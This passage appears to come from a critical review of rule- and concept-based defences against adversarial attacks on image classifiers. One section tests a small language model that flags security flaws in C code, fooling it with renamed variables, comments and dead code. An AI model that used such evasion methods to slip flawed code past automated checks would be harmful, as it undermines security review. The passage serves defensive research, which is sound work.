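In the Gödel version, the stop-sign score is the larger of the two numbers on the clean picture, so the gradient depends only on that score until the attack lowers it to 0.2. For this rule, the attack therefore starts as an ordinary attack on the label. In the product version, all three values affect the gradient from the start.

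Dankworth and colleagues also prove that the outputs that break a rule like this one are a subset of those that count as successes in an ordinary attack. This follows almost directly from the definition, since breaking the rule requires a wrong label while the concepts stay on. Having fewer successful outputs makes the attack harder, but doesn't by itself make the resulting pictures better for training. The set of successful outputs also grows again as rules are added, because an attacker only has to break one of them.

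### Retraining on pictures that break the rules

The experiments used five networks, from the small LeNet-5 to a vision transformer (ViT). Dankworth and colleagues retrained each network on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures and kept the concept classifiers fixed. One version of the attacked pictures came from ordinary PGD and another from attacks that made pictures break the rules. As a control, they also reversed the rule attack so that it made pictures follow the rules more closely.

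F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a class's pictures the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. These are the reported F1 scores on pictures of German traffic signs attacked with PGD.

| Network | No retraining | Retrained on PGD | Retrained on broken rules | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
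| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| ViT | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

Retraining on broken rules nearly matched PGD retraining in ResNet-8 and VGG-16, but fell 8 to 18 points short in the other three networks. PGD retraining had an advantage because the test used the same kind of attack. Even so, the table contains no evidence that the rules add robustness that PGD retraining lacks.

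The control is stronger evidence against the rules being responsible for the robustness. If they were, training on pictures that follow the rules too closely should have helped much less than training on pictures that break them. It helped just as much in LeNet-5 and more in M3. The likely reason is that the attack used to make these pictures was also a good ordinary attack. It changed the label on 87% of signs in LeNet-5 and 91% in M3, compared with 69% and 77% for the attack that broke the rules. In the other three networks, both attacks changed the label on almost every picture, and training on the rule-breaking pictures came out 3 to 6 points ahead. Some of that lead may be real, although the scores varied by up to 8 points between training runs.

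The test itself also has a problem. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit for colour photographs. Dankworth and colleagues chose this limit on handwritten digits and used it throughout. On those digits, the LeNet-5 retrained on PGD scored 0.997 on both attacked and clean pictures. Adversarially trained networks in earlier studies kept about 88% to 93% accuracy on the same digits at the same limit.

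An attack of this size that does no damage was probably not aimed at the retrained network. The scores seem to come from pictures made once against the original networks and then reused. If so, they measure resistance to old attacks, and a new attack aimed at the retrained network could do far more harm.

### Shortcuts, and concepts that drift

Dankworth and colleagues make a stronger case for using rules to counter shortcuts. They pasted a 5×5-pixel coloured square onto each traffic sign, with a different colour for every class, so a network could learn the colour and ignore the sign. The original ViT did this and scored only 0.132 on pictures where the shortcut no longer helped.

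Retraining raised that score to 0.926 with PGD and 0.939 with broken rules. The control reached 0.925, so the direction of the attack does seem to matter here. But the effect is small, and about half of it is unrelated to shortcuts, because on signs without rectangles the ViT scored 0.932 with PGD and 0.939 with broken rules. Retraining of any kind produced nearly all of the recovery. Changes of up to 0.3 per pixel may have scrambled the rectangles' colours, and if the clean half of the retraining pictures had no rectangles, that alone would explain most of the improvement.

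Retraining on broken rules did not make the rules harder to break. When Dankworth and colleagues tested the networks on pictures from the rule attack, the ViT retrained on broken rules satisfied 56% of the rules, while the ViT retrained on PGD satisfied 65%. For each of the other four networks, the two kinds of retraining gave results within half a percentage point of each other.

Those percentages are hard to interpret, as Dankworth and colleagues acknowledge, because most pictures that don't show a stop sign automatically satisfy a rule about stop signs. After retraining, VGG-16 satisfied about 96% of the rules, although its concept classifiers could recognise almost none of the symbols on the signs. Their average F1 for symbols had fallen from 0.653 to 0.015, and their F1 for "circle" from 1.0 to 0.463. PGD retraining had much the same effect.

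The classifiers stayed fixed while the encoder changed, so they no longer measured the concepts they were named after. This drift threatens any defence with fixed predicates. M3's symbol classifiers improved after retraining, so the drift isn't always harmful, but a defender would have to check each concept again.

Even before any attack, the classifier for the word "STOP" in the original ViT had an F1 of 0.196, although the classifiers for shapes and colours were almost perfect. The full rule for a stop sign requires an octagon, the colour red and that word, so an attack on the rule was partly an attack on a concept the network already detected poorly.

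The rules also conflict. The list defines "no entry" as a white circle with a red border, which also describes every speed-limit sign, so a correctly recognised 30 sign breaks the rule. On the digits, one rule requires every eight to contain a crossing and another allows crossings only in fours and sevens, so a network that follows one has to break the other. Mistakes like these are easy to make even with eight kinds of sign, and writing rules for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be much harder.

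### The same method on computer code

Dankworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model that classifies C functions by whether they contain a security flaw. The model was a small version of Qwen-3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters. Five linear classifiers were good at detecting concepts such as an unsafe memory operation or a missing bounds check. The rule was that an unsafe operation together with at least one of four warning signs implies a flaw.

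The attacker renamed variables, added comments or inserted code that never runs, none of which changes what the function does. One set of training examples contained functions where these edits changed the model's answer, and the other contained functions where they changed whether the model satisfied the rule.

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.649 | 0.569 |
| Retrained on changed answers | 0.589 | 0.423 |
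| Retrained on changed rules | 0.650 | 0.587 |

Retraining on rule-based examples avoided the loss of performance on unaltered code that ordinary adversarial retraining caused. The gain over the original model is well within the variation between runs, and ordinary retraining was very unstable, with recall varying by 28 points. Because these scores come from unaltered code, they don't show whether either model became harder to fool.

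### Checking whether the labels agree

A network can also use rules to check its labels for each new picture, and reject the picture if the labels break a rule. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) describes such a check for networks that can give one picture several labels. One example has four labels and four rules: a cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, a vehicle is not an animal, and every picture shows at least one of the four.

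They use the product version of fuzzy logic and add up how badly the scores violate each rule. For example, the rule "a cat is an animal" adds the cat score times (1 − the animal score). The system rejects the picture if the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an attacker wants a picture of a motorbike to be classified as a cat. With invented scores, the total changes as follows.

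| Changes so far | Motorbike | Vehicle | Cat | Animal | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Swap motorbike for cat | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Raise animal as well | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Lower vehicle as well | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.28 |

The attacker passes the check only by changing all four scores. If only the label changes, the input is classified as a cat but also as a vehicle and not an animal, which breaks the rules. The main argument for rules as a defence is that they connect the label to other predictions, so the attacker has to fool several predictors consistently with the same small change.

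The fourth rule is needed because an "if" rule is true whenever its condition is false. Without the fourth rule, an attacker could pass the check by lowering every score until the network detects nothing in the picture.

Melacci and colleagues tested the check on three image datasets: animals with properties such as "lays eggs", CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones, and photographs of objects with labelled parts. They also trained some networks to follow the rules, which improved ordinary performance a little. F1 on CIFAR-100 rose from 59.3% to 64.0%, partly because only 30% of the training pictures had labels and the rules supplied some of the missing information.

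When the attacker knew nothing about the rules, the check caught many attacks on all three collections. But the scores overstate how well the system works, because every attacked picture it rejects counts as a success. A system that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. The threshold was set to reject about 10% of ordinary validation pictures, which is a high rate for many uses.

### When the labels fail together

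The check was weakest on CIFAR-100. Melacci and colleagues examined the pictures that passed it and often found a wrong class together with the matching broader class. For example, an attacker who turned a picture into a tulip would usually also get the label "flower" without targeting it. Both labels come from the same ResNet-50 features, so features that look like a tulip's also look like a flower's.

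Melacci and colleagues call two labels strongly paired when the network satisfies the rules about equally well on ordinary pictures and on unusual ones nearby. A check on paired labels can't detect an attack, because the labels still satisfy the rules on the attacker's pictures. Training a network to obey the rules may make attacks harder to detect, because it teaches the network to produce labels that agree, and the check only flags labels that don't. On the photographs with labelled parts, the check worked better in networks that had not trained on the rules. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts, but stronger pairing could also have contributed.

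VisionLogic's predicates would have the same problem. They all come from one encoder, so a feature adversary can match them all at once.

Melacci and colleagues also built an attack that takes the rules into account. It adds the total rule violation to the quantity the attacker tries to minimise, so the search favours wrong answers that are consistent with the rules. The check helped much less against this attack, but it still helped a little. They say the attack always succeeds if it can change the picture enough.

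The tests allowed only small changes to each picture. On CIFAR-100, the largest limit on the combined size of all the changes was 0.2. Spread evenly over a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that is less than one brightness step per value, compared with eight in the usual tests. The attack designed to use the rules was also probably not the strongest possible. On the animal pictures, one of the standard attacks from AutoAttack usually did more damage without using the rules.

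They suggest that real attackers often won't know the rules. That may be true of a company's internal rules about its own data, but an attacker can easily guess a rule such as "cats are animals". *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) presents attacks whose wrong labels agree with a network of known relations between classes.

The check still helped when Melacci and colleagues changed four of the animal rules or added four false ones, because the correct rules outweighed the wrong ones. Removing the rules about birds and mammals weakened the check against an attacker who didn't know the rules, but the number of rules made no consistent difference against an attacker who did.

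Rules help more when they describe which inputs are possible. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) studied records of network traffic and features of phishing sites, where some combinations of values are impossible. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples made by PGD broke rules learned from the data, so a simple check would catch them. When the researchers moved the examples to the nearest point that obeyed the rules, the model regained 34% of its accuracy in one domain, so the attacks evidently kept much of their effect. Images have few such rules, because almost any pattern of pixels is a possible image.

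### Giving the concepts their own detectors

If labels fail together because they share an encoder, a defender can recognise the concepts with separate models. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) does this for traffic signs. A main network classifies the sign, and other detectors identify its colour, shape and content. These detectors can use older image-processing methods, which may have different weaknesses.

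The system uses two kinds of rule. In one, a concept is enough for the answer, as when the word "STOP" implies a stop sign. In the other, the answer requires the concept, as a stop sign requires an octagon. Each model gives a 0 or a 1, and the system says "stop sign" if this total is positive:

$$b + w_*(2s_*-1) + \sum_i w_i\, s_i - \sum_j w_j\,(1-s_j).$$

Here $s_*$ is the main network's answer, the $s_i$ are concepts that are enough to identify a stop sign, and the $s_j$ are concepts that a stop sign requires. The weights $w$ reflect how reliable each model is, and $b$ is a constant.

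Suppose $b$ is 0, the main network has a weight of 2, and the "STOP" and octagon detectors have weights of 3 each. An attacker makes the main network classify a round speed-limit sign as a stop sign. The main network contributes 2, the missing octagon subtracts 3, and the total of −1 gives the right answer. If the same change also fools the octagon detector, the total is 2 and the attack succeeds. The "STOP" detector protects against the opposite attack, in which the main network misses a real stop sign.

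Gürel and colleagues prove that enough detectors make such a system almost always right, provided that their errors are independent once the true answer and the presence of an attack are given. In the simplest case there are $n$ detectors of each kind. Each one reports its evidence correctly with probability $\alpha$ and reports false evidence with probability $\epsilon$, and accuracy is at least

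$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2}.$$

The proof seems to count $n$ independent detectors when there are $2n$, which would make the correct exponent $-n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2$. The conclusion that accuracy approaches 100% still holds. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the corrected formula guarantees about 84% accuracy with five detectors of each kind and 97% with ten.

This result depends entirely on the detectors failing independently. If any change that fools one detector fools them all, accuracy stays at 80% however many there are. Attackers have good reason to look for such changes, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. In this simple case, the main network is always right on clean pictures and always wrong on attacked ones, and the best weight for it is zero, so the detectors replace it more than they protect it.

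The experiments used 12 kinds of German traffic sign and PGD with 1,000 steps.

| Main network | Clean, alone | Clean, with detectors | Attacked at 8/255, alone | Attacked at 8/255, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 98.28% | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 93.72% | 96.79% | 71.76% | 81.58% |
| Adversarially trained at 16/255 | 84.54% | 94.68% | 71.89% | 85.55% |

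These gains are far larger than those from protecting unnamed neurons, and the detectors also restored most of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. They helped against other kinds of attack too. With stickers on 40 stop signs, the ordinary network recognised two on its own and 35 with the detectors.

However, the attacks in the table targeted only the main network. Some detectors have no gradient, so Gürel and colleagues could not run PGD on the whole system. A picture designed to fool the main network would not necessarily fool an octagon detector that works differently. The results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the detectors or can't reach them.

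The only attack on the whole system trained a new network to copy the system's answers and then attacked the copy. This test is useful, but it relies on the copy sharing the weaknesses of a system made of quite different parts. A stronger attacker could replace the detectors that have no gradient with smooth approximations, as Athalye and colleagues did with other defences, and search for a change that fools every part of the system at once. Nobody has tried this yet, so the reported gains are an upper estimate.

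Gürel and colleagues also assumed a different share of attacked pictures for each kind of attack when they set the weights: 0.8 for PGD, 0.4 for stickers and 0.2 for fog and similar corruptions. A defender wouldn't know which share to choose, but the system still helped against all 46 attacks and corruptions with the share fixed at 0.5.

### Letting the concepts decide

A checking system takes the label the network has assigned and tests whether it contradicts the predicted concepts. A concept bottleneck model computes the class from the predicted concepts alone, so the label and the concepts always agree.

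How much this protects a classifier depends on how many concepts separate the classes. Suppose a model describes traffic signs by on-or-off concepts and picks the class whose description differs in the fewest concepts from what it detects. A stop sign is octagonal, red and marked "STOP". A 30 sign is round, white with a red border and marked "30". The two descriptions differ in six concepts, so the model still gives the right answer if an attacker flips any two, but flipping three can produce a tie.

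A 30 sign and a 50 sign are both round with a red border, so they differ in only two concepts, "30" and "50". Flipping one of these produces a tie, and switching "30" off and "50" on changes the answer. An attacker who would accept any wrong label will choose the closest class, so the most similar pair of signs limits the protection. In Dankworth and colleagues' original networks, the concept classifiers for the numbers were also among the least reliable, with F1 scores of 0.15 to 0.64 for "30", "50" and "120".

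*Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) describes attacks that defeat chosen concept classifiers while largely preserving the accuracy of the others. The paper treats side effects as the main difficulty, because a change that defeats one classifier may disturb another even when the concepts are unrelated. A consistency check relies on those side effects, which the attack is designed to avoid.

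A defender could add more concepts to separate similar signs, for example by having several classifiers read the number in different ways. The extra concepts would help only if a single change to the picture couldn't flip them all. A single change often can when the concepts share an encoder, which is the same problem as with the tulip and the flower.
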